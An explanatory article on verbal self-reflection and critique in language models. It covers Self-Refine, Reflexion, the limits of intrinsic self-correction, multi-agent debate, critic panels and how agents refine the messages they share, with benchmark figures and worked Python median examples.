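# Verbal self-reflection and critique in multi-agent language model systems

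## What is verbal self-reflection in a language model?

Verbal self-reflection is a method for improving a language model's output without retraining it. The model attempts a task, reviews the result, writes down in ordinary words what went wrong, and tries again with that note included in its input. Researchers developed the method in 2023 for single models. Others soon applied it to teams of models, which criticise one another's answers and share written lessons.

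A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training and stay fixed while people use it. Its information about the current task comes from its context, which is all the text it receives before writing its next output. Nothing else carries over between calls, so a note about a failed attempt helps only if another program adds it to the next context.

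An agent is a language model that has a role, a memory and sometimes tools, and acts over several steps. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the term "harness" for the surrounding code that turns a model into an agent. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools and stores any information that should be kept. In a team of agents, it also passes messages, which are pieces of text that one agent writes and another reads as part of its context.

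### Draft, critique, revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the plainest version of the loop from one model and three prompts. The first prompt asks for a draft y₀ of an answer to the task x. The second shows the model the task and the draft and asks for a critique f₀, a written judgement of what is wrong or could be better. The third asks for a new draft in the light of that critique. Each revision sees the whole history so far:

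yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the same model throughout. The loop ends after a fixed number of passes (four at most in the experiments) or when the critique contains a signal to stop. The critique prompt includes worked examples, chosen to make the model name a specific fault and a specific remedy. For example, if a program adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, a good critique is that its loop is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum in one step.

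Results varied widely across seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue replies preferred over the alternative rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, as judged by GPT-4 itself, and the share of programs successfully sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. The score on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The gain there was small because ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left nothing to revise. When the model received an outside signal that its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points.

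### Reflexion

Self-Refine improves a single output. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) designed *Reflexion* to help an agent that has failed a whole task start over and do better by using what it wrote about the failure. They divided the work among an actor, an evaluator and a reflector, which can all be the same model with different prompts.

1. The actor attempts the task. The harness records what the actor did and what came back.
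2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It may be a language model, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or a comparison with the known answer.
3. If the attempt passes, the loop ends. Otherwise the reflector reads the record, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a reflection: why the attempt failed and what to do instead.
4. The harness adds the reflection to memory and keeps only the latest few, usually one to three, because the context has limited room.
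5. The harness resets the task, and the actor begins a new trial with the memory in its context.

Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement, after reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to favour actions that brought higher rewards. In a neural network, the adjustment is a gradient step, which uses calculus to find the direction in which to change each weight. Reflexion treats the fixed model and its memory together as the policy. Adding a sentence to the memory changes how the agent behaves, and therefore its policy, without changing any weights.

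The analogy with a gradient is limited, because the method computes no derivative and nothing ensures that the reflection leads to improvement. There is no proof that repeated trials converge on a good policy, and Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success and can get stuck. The agent also loses the lesson once the harness drops it from memory. However, the method needs only a handful of trials instead of a training run, and a written reflection can attribute a failure to a particular step, while a score alone leaves the agent to guess.

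A small example shows the parts at work. Suppose the task is a function for the median of a list, and the first trial produces this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

For [5, 1, 3] the function correctly returns 3. For [1, 2, 3, 4] a test expects 2.5, and the function returns 3, because Python counts positions from zero and position 2 holds the third number. The evaluator reports the failed test. The reflector writes: "I returned the element at position n // 2. That is the middle only when n is odd. When n is even, average the elements at positions n // 2 − 1 and n // 2." With that note in context, the second trial produces:

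```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The function now returns 2.5 and the loop stops. The test showed that the code was wrong, and the model worked out why in its reflection. If the test suite had contained only lists of odd length, the loop would have stopped after the first trial and reported success.

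### The original results

Three benchmarks made Reflexion's name. The source of feedback differs in each, and it matters a good deal for how to read the numbers.

| Benchmark | Task | What judged each attempt | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 household tasks in a text simulation | Completion signal from the simulation, plus a rule for spotting stuck attempts | About 22 points lower | 130 of 134 |
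| HotPotQA | 100 questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages (GPT-4 with search) | Exact match with the known answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval | Python functions from written descriptions (GPT-4) | Tests that the model wrote and an interpreter ran | 80% | 91% |

The ALFWorld comparison is fair because the agent without reflection could also reset and retry. That agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the reflecting agent kept solving new tasks over twelve trials. On HotPotQA, the agent learned after every trial whether its answer matched the answer key, which an ordinary user could not tell it. In that setting, reflection added 8 points over an agent that only had its previous attempt in memory.

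HumanEval comes closest to real use because the agent had no answer key and wrote its own tests, so its results depended on how good those tests were. Of the HumanEval solutions that passed the agent's tests, 1.4% were wrong. On MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, 16.3% of the passing solutions were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below plain GPT-4's 80.1%.

Shinn and colleagues then tested the parts of Reflexion separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The plain model solved 60%. Adding tests without written reflections also gave 60%, adding both gave 68%, and adding reflections without tests gave 52%. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke good code. A difference of 8 points is only four problems, so the effect sizes are rough, but the pattern has held up in later work. On WebShop, a simulated online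 shop, the agent showed no improvement after four trials, and the team ended the run. With starchat-beta, a weak open model, the HumanEval score was 26% with or without Reflexion.

### With and without the answer key

The results so far mix two situations. In the first, the model receives external feedback, which is information about an attempt from outside the models, such as a test result or a known answer. In the second, called intrinsic self-correction, the model receives no such information and has to decide for itself whether to change its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" and tested both situations with the same loop, in which the model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two reviews. In one version the experimenters used the known answer to stop the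 loop as soon as the model was right, and in the other they withheld it.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Known answer halts the loop | Known answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
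| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Without the known answer, every gain turned into a loss, because nothing stopped the model from abandoning answers that were already right. On multiple-choice questions, access to the known answer can account for nearly all of the gain. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Guessing at random among the untried options, and stopping once the guess matched the known answer, would gain about 12 points in two retries, compared with the 13.9 points that GPT-3.5 gained.

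Huang and colleagues tried several wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer. They also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model must write text that includes a long list of given concepts. The critique prompt stated this requirement more fully than the opening prompt did. When they put the full requirement in the opening prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and the revision scored 75.1%.

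External feedback helps only if the model acts on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that could run a link checker on their own citations. In the final answers, 0.6% of links were dead with GPT-5.1, compared with 7.5% with the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano did worse because it called the checker and then proposed the same bad links again, in some cases over 14 rounds.

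### Degeneration of thought

GPT-3.5 changed its answers far too readily on CommonSenseQA. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) calls the opposite fault "degeneration of thought." Once a model has confidently settled on an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, so if the answer is wrong, the model repeats the flawed reasoning and judges it correct.

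In one example, a model is asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is 4, because the ratio of the circumferences gives three turns and the trip around the larger circle adds one more, which is easy to miss. The model answered 3. When asked to reflect, it said that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula and calculated correctly, and it confirmed its answer. On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% without reflection and 27.5% with it, a difference of three questions.

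Liang and colleagues suggest three causes: biases absorbed in training, a tendency to stick to first answers, and the lack of outside feedback. The first two draw on the psychology of human self-reflection and are hard to identify in a model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) studies a factor that is easier to test, the location of the error. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's question. The 14 open models tested, none specially trained for reasoning, were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text, even though they had the knowledge to fix it.

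The likely reason is that training conversations almost never show a speaker correcting an error halfway through. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of such corrections cut the gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89%. Tests with planted errors overstate how well models correct mistakes, though. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. This low rate matters for systems in which one copy of a model reviews another's answers.

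### Do current models correct themselves?

Some do, on some tasks, and the pattern is fairly regular. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind it. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

One of Zhang's models, a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, started at 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K. Revision corrected 48.1% of its errors and spoiled 4.2% of its correct answers, for a gain of 6.5 points. A model with the same two rates but a starting accuracy of 95% would lose about 1.6 points, because it would have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. To break even, it would have to correct a larger share of its errors or spoil a smaller share of its correct answers.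 Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

Some of the reported gains are probably not corrections. A grading program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find it in the model's text, so a second pass can raise the score by stating the same answer in a form the program can read. This may have contributed to Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, since 17.4% is a suspiciously low start for that model on school arithmetic. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) found that this effect outweighed real changes of answer where unreadable answers were common. In a small check on two very large models, apparent gains ran as high as 27.5 points, but the part due to changed answers was zero in all five comparisons.

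Self-correction works better on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. When the models reviewed their answers, they corrected about 66% of their errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that offer no such check, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point.

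Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. This working is full of phrases like "let me double-check", but two studies found that such checks rarely corrected a wrong answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, marked each candidate answer in the working of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections after the first candidate left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports similar results for checks made after the answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by fixing their formatting, while QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

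These counts leave out errors that a model corrects before it first commits to an answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) finds that such corrections are sparse in a small reasoning model's successful reasoning, but sometimes raise the chance of success substantially. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for another small model, whose accuracy was 2.6% when its reasoning changed course and 16.4% when it did not. Hard problems presumably provoke more changes of course, so the gap need not mean that changing course lowers accuracy.

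Self-critique has helped most clearly in proof-writing. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had one model write a proof, list its errors and gaps, and revise it, without any tools. The loop accepted a proof only after it had passed five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when each chose the best of 32 attempts. Part of that difference comes from computing power. When *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reran the procedure on other problems, it allowed up to 30 cycles of checking and fixing in each run and up to 100 parallel runs.

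*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to assess its own proofs reliably. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even where a separate verifier, a model trained to grade proofs, easily found flaws. About a quarter of the training reward then depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof. After that, repeated self-checking improved the proofs, and with heavy computation the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The model received no outside feedback while it worked on a problem, but its training had drawn on outside judgement, because mathematicians graded the first proofs used to train the verifier.

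Research on agents has moved in the same direction. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects failed and successful attempts at the same tool-use tasks, extracts recovery rules by comparing them, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model until it recovers without the rules in its context. The paper objects that in Reflexion and Self-Refine, the policy that failed also writes the critique, so the critique rarely contradicts a tool output that is well-formed but wrong.

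## How is reflection spread over several agents?

If the policy that failed is a poor judge of its own failure, another agent can write the critique. This agent can be a different model, or the same model in a separate call with different instructions and context. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), for example, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts a physics puzzle. If it fails, the harness sends the record of the attempt to a separate call of the same model, which returns at most five sentences of advice for the next trial.

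### Five design choices

The designer of a multi-agent system must choose who writes the critique, who reads it, what it covers, when it comes, and who decides what happens next.

A critique can be about an answer, a course of action (such as a series of searches) or a message that one agent sent to another. It can come within a trial, before the team commits to an answer, or between trials, once the team knows that it failed. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) distinguishes Self-Refine from Reflexion by this timing. A reflection written between trials can draw on the outcome, while a critique within a trial often relies only on the agents' own judgement. A method's name does not reliably indicate when the critique happens. For example, the code of *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) includes a "ReflexionAgent" that works within a single trial, in which a critic reviews a solver's answer up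 to five times, stopping once it declares the answer correct.

The actor, the critic or a third agent can decide whether work needs revision and who should revise it. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a system for designing mechanical parts, the critic chooses which fault to fix first and which agent should fix it, and the work continues until the critic approves. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) trains a controller that reads each draft and either stops or picks the model that will revise it. The controller came close to the accuracy of the strongest model in the team while sending that model fewer than a quarter of the calls.

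Four arrangements cover most of the systems in this literature.

| Arrangement | Who writes the critique | Who reads it | What it is about | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in a pipeline | One reviewer | The agent that did the work | A draft answer | Within a trial | The reviewer |
| Peers in debate | Every agent | Every other agent | The other agents' answers | Within a trial | The agents, by agreeing, or a judge |
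| Panel of critics with a judge | Several critics | The judge, then the actor | A failed attempt | Between trials | The judge writes the reflection; the evaluator ends the loop |
| Reflector for each role | One reflector per role | The agent in that role | That agent's own part in the failure | Between trials | The evaluator |

The faulty median function from the previous section shows how they differ. It returns the element at position n // 2, so it fails on lists of even length.

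### A reviewer in a pipeline

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order and the last one checks the result. For example, to compute a median, a planner writes "sort the list and return the middle value", a coder writes the function, and a reviewer reads both. A good reviewer tries [1, 2, 3, 4] by hand, sees that the function returns 3 instead of 2.5, and sends the code back. If the reviewer is careless and approves the code, the error remains in the final output. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), systems in commercial use tend to settle after one or two passes of critique.

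The reviewer's power to approve answers can matter more than what it writes. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. Each team had six cycles per problem. Whenever the reviewer approved an answer, the harness submitted it to an evaluator that had the solution. The evaluator returned a verdict, with a hint if the answer was wrong. In a second kind of team, all three agents had the same prompt and no roles.

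Removing the roles nearly eliminated the division of labour, because every agent then solved the whole problem. Removing them did not lower the accuracy of the first submitted answer for any of the three models tested, but teams with and without roles differed in how often they recovered from a wrong first answer. With Google's gemma-4, the team without roles went on to solve 60.9% of such problems, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles.

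Much of this gap seems to arise because the reviewer often withholds approval. On problems where gemma-4's first answer was wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of 316 such cases, the team with roles submitted nothing and so received no hints. Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but had the team submit an answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 problems, the share of failures that the team repaired rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. This was a single exploratory run with one model, and the set-up favours frequent submission because the evaluator had access to the correct answer and gave hints without penalty. A strict reviewer may still be useful where outside checks are expensive or unreliable.

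### Peers in debate

In a debate there is no fixed split between worker and reviewer. Two groups proposed versions of the idea in May 2023. In the version of Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, the procedure has three steps:

1. Several copies of one model answer the question separately.
2. The harness adds the other agents' answers to each agent's context and asks for an updated answer that takes them into account.
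3. The agents repeat the exchange for a set number of rounds.

The agents are not instructed to list errors, so the critique is whatever they write while revising. In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other answered 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected its number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it reached the correct answer of 595.

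Most of the experiments used ChatGPT, with three agents and two rounds. Compared with a single agent, debate raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic, from 77.0% to 85.0% on school mathematics and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A single agent that reflected on its own answer scored 72.1%, 75.0% and 57.7% on the same three tests. The margins of error are about two to five points, so the gain on arithmetic is the most certain. Three agents also have three chances to find the right answer, and a later section covers whether debate improves on a simple vote.

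The agents nearly always ended up with a common answer, sometimes a correct one that none of them had started with. Du and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the agents will agree, or that an answer they agree on will be correct. They also found that the models rather easily changed their answers to match one another's, and that prompts encouraging them to keep their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

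In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues have an affirmative debater answer first and a negative debater, who is told to disagree, give its own answer. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution or should continue. If there is still no solution after three rounds, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. On the rolling-circle puzzle, where self-reflection had confirmed the wrong answer of 3, the negative debater pointed out the extra turn and the judge chose 4. On the full set of 200 trick questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 37.0% with debate and 27.5% with self-reflection, while GPT-4 scored 51.0% with neither method.

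More debate did not always improve results. On a translation task, debaters told to disagree on every point did worse than those given milder instructions, and continuing the debate past the point where the judge would have stopped it also made the translations worse. Human ratings fell from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.49 with four, apparently because the models lost track of the longer transcripts.

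The judge may also be biased. When GPT-4 judged a debate between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it chose the GPT-4 side 136 times to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative, and 120 to 77 when GPT-4 argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was the stronger debater and may have had the better translation more often.

For the median task, suppose that two of three agents write the faulty function and the third writes this line:

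```python
return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

It is correct for both odd and even lengths, because the two positions are the same when n is odd. The other two agents may see why it works and adopt it, but the third may just as easily give in to the majority. Since no agent runs the code, the correct version's only advantage is the quality of the arguments for it.

### Critics and reflectors between trials

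The remaining arrangements begin only after an attempt has failed. Suppose the faulty function has failed the test on [1, 2, 3, 4]. In a panel, each critic reads the code and the test result and writes its own diagnosis. One notes that the code has no case for even lengths. Another blames the integer division and proposes replacing // with /, which would crash the program because positions in a Python list must be integers. The judge compares the diagnoses, drops the bad one and writes a single reflection for the coder's memory, so the coder sees none of the discussion unless the judge includes it.

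A separate reflector for each role is useful when several agents contributed to the failure. Suppose one agent wrote a function to compute medians and another tested it only on lists of odd length. The code passes, and a user later finds that it fails on lists of even length. The coder's reflector writes that these lists need the average of the two middle values. The tester's reflector writes that its tests left out a whole class of inputs, a lesson that also applies to tasks unrelated to medians. A single reflection addressed to the coder would leave out the tester's lesson. The main difficulty is working out whose action caused the failure, which COPPER, a system described in a later section, is meant to solve.

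### Why might a second agent help?

A second agent can differ from the first in its context, its instructions or its model. The evidence is best for context.

Tsui, whose experiments the previous section described, calls a model's weakness at correcting errors in its own text the "self-correction blind spot" and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

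A blind spot of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply but sometimes recovers from one in the user's message. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of a set of trivial questions correctly when the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, but 42.7% when the same wrong answer was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 0.57.

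Tsui used three sets of errors. The accuracies below are averages for the models without special training in reasoning.

| Errors | Number | In the model's own text | In the user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% |
| Errors planted in solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% |
| Errors that models had made in harder mathematics | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% |

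Tsui also found a pattern of activity inside two small models that depends on whose turn in the conversation contains the error. Shifting activity in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, towards the pattern for the user's text raised its recovery rate on the school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, without changing the input.

When a harness passes one agent's answer to another, the receiving agent reads any errors in it as somebody else's. Tsui suggests that teams of agents may partly avoid the blind spot for this reason, but did not test a team. The benefit may be smaller in practice because, as the previous section noted, models catch few of their own natural mistakes even when they see them as the user's. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot on planted errors. However, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models, including reasoning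 models, often rate their own code more favourably in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh context.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh contexts directly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is high only if the reviewer finds many of the planted errors and raises few other complaints.

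| What the reviewer had in context | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced it | 27.1% |
| The finished piece and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and a first review, for a second review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old one. Its lead over a single review in the old session was only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review as well, but Song withdrew that finding after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. A second review therefore seems better done in a fresh session, but the experiment doesn't show that a fresh session improves the first review.

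*RealCritic* (2025) found a larger difference when it measured critiques by the corrections that followed. When models criticised their own solutions, they typically repaired under 5% of the wrong ones. When they criticised solutions from elsewhere, they repaired 30% to 45% on basic tasks, but they were also more likely to make correct ones wrong. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of an outside critic, because a model's own wrong answers are to questions it finds hard, while another model's wrong answers include many to questions the critic would have got right anyway.

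Giving agents different instructions is easier than giving them different models, but a role prompt may not give an agent the skill its role name suggests. Yang and colleagues' role prompts changed which agent did what but did not improve the first answer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested prompts that cast a model as an expert and found that every version lowered its accuracy on MMLU. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended replies, long expert personas raised scores for extracting information and for science questions but lowered them for coding and mathematics. Calling a critic a senior engineer may therefore change what it comments on while making it slightly worse at programming.

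A model with different training may make different mistakes, but models' mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an analysis of 71 models in which two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The overlap was greater when the models came from the same developer or were both accurate, so the best available critic for a strong model may share many of its errors. The same review describes an experiment on deciding when to decline a question. Feedback from other models helped weak models more than feedback from the same model in another persona, while the reverse was true for the strongest model.

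*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested debates between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that mixed teams did no better on average than teams built entirely from the best model. Mixed teams averaged 72.9% on one group of tasks and 61.9% on another, compared with 72.9% and 62.6% for teams of the best model and 63.6% and 29.3% for teams of the worst. Mixing did protect against choosing a bad model, which has some value when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

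### Multi-Agent Reflexion

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, combined Reflexion with debate. When they reran Reflexion, they found that the reflector often restated the actor's faulty reasoning or defended it, and that in programming tasks the same indexing mistakes came back after each reflection. Their system, Multi-Agent Reflexion, keeps the rest of the Reflexion loop and replaces the single reflector with a panel, which meets after each failed attempt:

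1. The judge passes on the actor's reasoning and asks each critic for a diagnosis.
2. The critics read one another's diagnoses, say whether they agree, and refine their own.
3. If the critics disagree, they debate once more, for at most two rounds in all.
4. The judge combines the discussion into one "consensus reflection", which goes into the actor's memory for the next trial.

The critics are personas, or characters, that prompts assign to the same model. Ozer and colleagues designed them to differ in how much evidence they demand, how actively they look for other explanations, and how strictly they apply the task's requirements. For question answering, a "Verifier" checks each claim against the evidence, and a "Skeptic" assumes that the earlier reasoning contains unjustified leaps. For programming, the personas have job titles such as senior engineer, quality-assurance engineer and code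 reviewer. GPT-3.5-Turbo played the actor, the critics and the judge, so the panel added separate contexts and different instructions but no new model.

| Benchmark (GPT-3.5) | No reflection | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 questions | 32.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

Ozer and colleagues compare their replication of Reflexion, which scored 44% on HotPotQA, with the original work, which scored 51%. Shinn and colleagues obtained the original score with GPT-4, so the replication's weaker model may account for the shortfall. On HumanEval, where both groups used GPT-4, the replication scored 89.4%, close to the original 91.0%.

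The panel's gains are less certain than they appear in the table. On HotPotQA, the gain is three questions out of 100, which a rerun could easily erase. On HumanEval, it is about ten of 164 problems, but the two methods may not have had the same number of trials. Ozer and colleagues describe two trials per problem for their replication of Reflexion and up to three for the panel. If Reflexion's 76.4% came from two trials, some of the improvement came from the extra attempt. They also ran each solution against the benchmark's hidden tests. If those results triggered the retries, a further attempt would raise the score even without critique.

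The panel also made more model calls, 300 to 400 per task, about three times as many as Reflexion. The experiments compare the complete panel with a single reflector, but they don't include a panel without personas or a single reflector that writes and merges three reflections. The personas, the debate, the judge and the extra computation are therefore all possible causes of the gain. Later comparisons at equal compute budgets help assess the role of the extra computation. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how much a panel would add to a current model.

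Two failure cases from the same paper show problems that more critics may not solve. The first, from single-agent Reflexion, involves a HumanEval task with the misleading name `double_the_difference`, in which the function must return the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the reflector wrote that the function was supposed to double the difference between the elements, and the actor rewrote the program accordingly. Ozer and colleagues present this as a reason for using outside critics. A critic that checked the reflection against the original description could catch the mistake, but a panel that only discussed why the code had failed might accept it. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that such false diagnoses arise systematically in Reflexion when the feedback is only "pass" or "fail" and the task requires many steps. The actor then carries the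 false lesson into later trials.

In the other case, the panel had the right answer. A HotPotQA question asks what kind of magazines *Woman's Era* and *Naj* are, and the answer key is "fortnightly women interest magazine". The system answered "women's interest magazines" in all five trials, and the exact-match rule marked it wrong each time, so the critics kept looking for an error in sound reasoning. In another run, the evaluator rejected a first answer that was also right in substance, and the reflections that followed led the actor to a wrong one.

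## How do agents improve the messages they send and the notes they share?

A message from one agent to another is harder to judge than a critique of an answer, which can be checked against the answer itself. The message affects the outcome only through what its reader does next, so the outcome can be bad after an accurate message that the reader misread, or good after a useless message that the reader didn't need.

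Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three ways a message can fail. Its format may leave out information the team needs, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the reader may use the right facts badly. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each agent reports only the probability that the two match, both correctly report 50% and learn nothing. They could tell whether the right connector arrived by exchanging the connector types instead.

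Having the receiver ask for what it needs can help the sender choose what to send. In one test, an agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and its partner knew which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, the pair answered all 100 questions correctly when the partner asked for its entry, but only 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the question. Packing tables of these sizes into a compact code removed the difference. With 1,024 entries, the packed table also reached the partner complete, but the partner got 3 of 25 questions wrong until it had more room to reason.

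The same kind of message can also help one reader and hinder another. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, express this as

value of a message = reader's gain from its content − extra burden of handling it

A message can burden its reader by distracting it or by using a format it handles poorly. In one set of experiments, a large Qwen model wrote short messages to a smaller one, which had to choose the next step of a task. On ContextBench, a coding benchmark where the reader lacked context, the messages raised the share of correct steps from 63.3% to 77.5%. On ToolSandbox, where the reader already saw most of what it needed, they lowered it from 88.9% to 65.3%. When the reader received the sender's whole context instead of a short message, its ContextBench score fell to 29.4%.

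*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a test that isolates the effect of a message by giving the agent reading it the same earlier reasoning and answer of its own each time and varying only the message. Agents in the middle of a task can't run this test because they see only one message and one outcome, so they have to judge the message some other way.

### Advice from the receiver

Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team*, leave the judgement to the receiver, which knows what it was planning and what information it lacked. Their system, LIET, controls agents that do housework together in a simulator:

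1. Each agent plans from what it can observe locally. A small fine-tuned model estimates how many steps each possible action would take.
2. At important moments, an agent writes a short message to its teammates. Its context includes the goal, its progress, the dialogue so far and a shared list of advice on writing messages.
3. The receiver takes the message into account when it chooses its next action.
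4. The receiver may also call a reflector, which considers how the message could have been more useful and rewrites the list of advice.
5. The new list replaces the old one, and every agent uses it when writing its next message.

The reflector's prompt contains the goal, the receiver's progress and past actions, the dialogue, the agents' current plans and the existing list of advice. The reflector's task is to combine the new experience with the earlier advice in an updated list of no more than 100 words. The receiver would not normally have the sender's plans, which let the reflector compare what the sender meant to do with what it wrote. However, the prompt contains no measure of whether the message saved any time. Old advice disappears whenever the reflector leaves it out of the new list.

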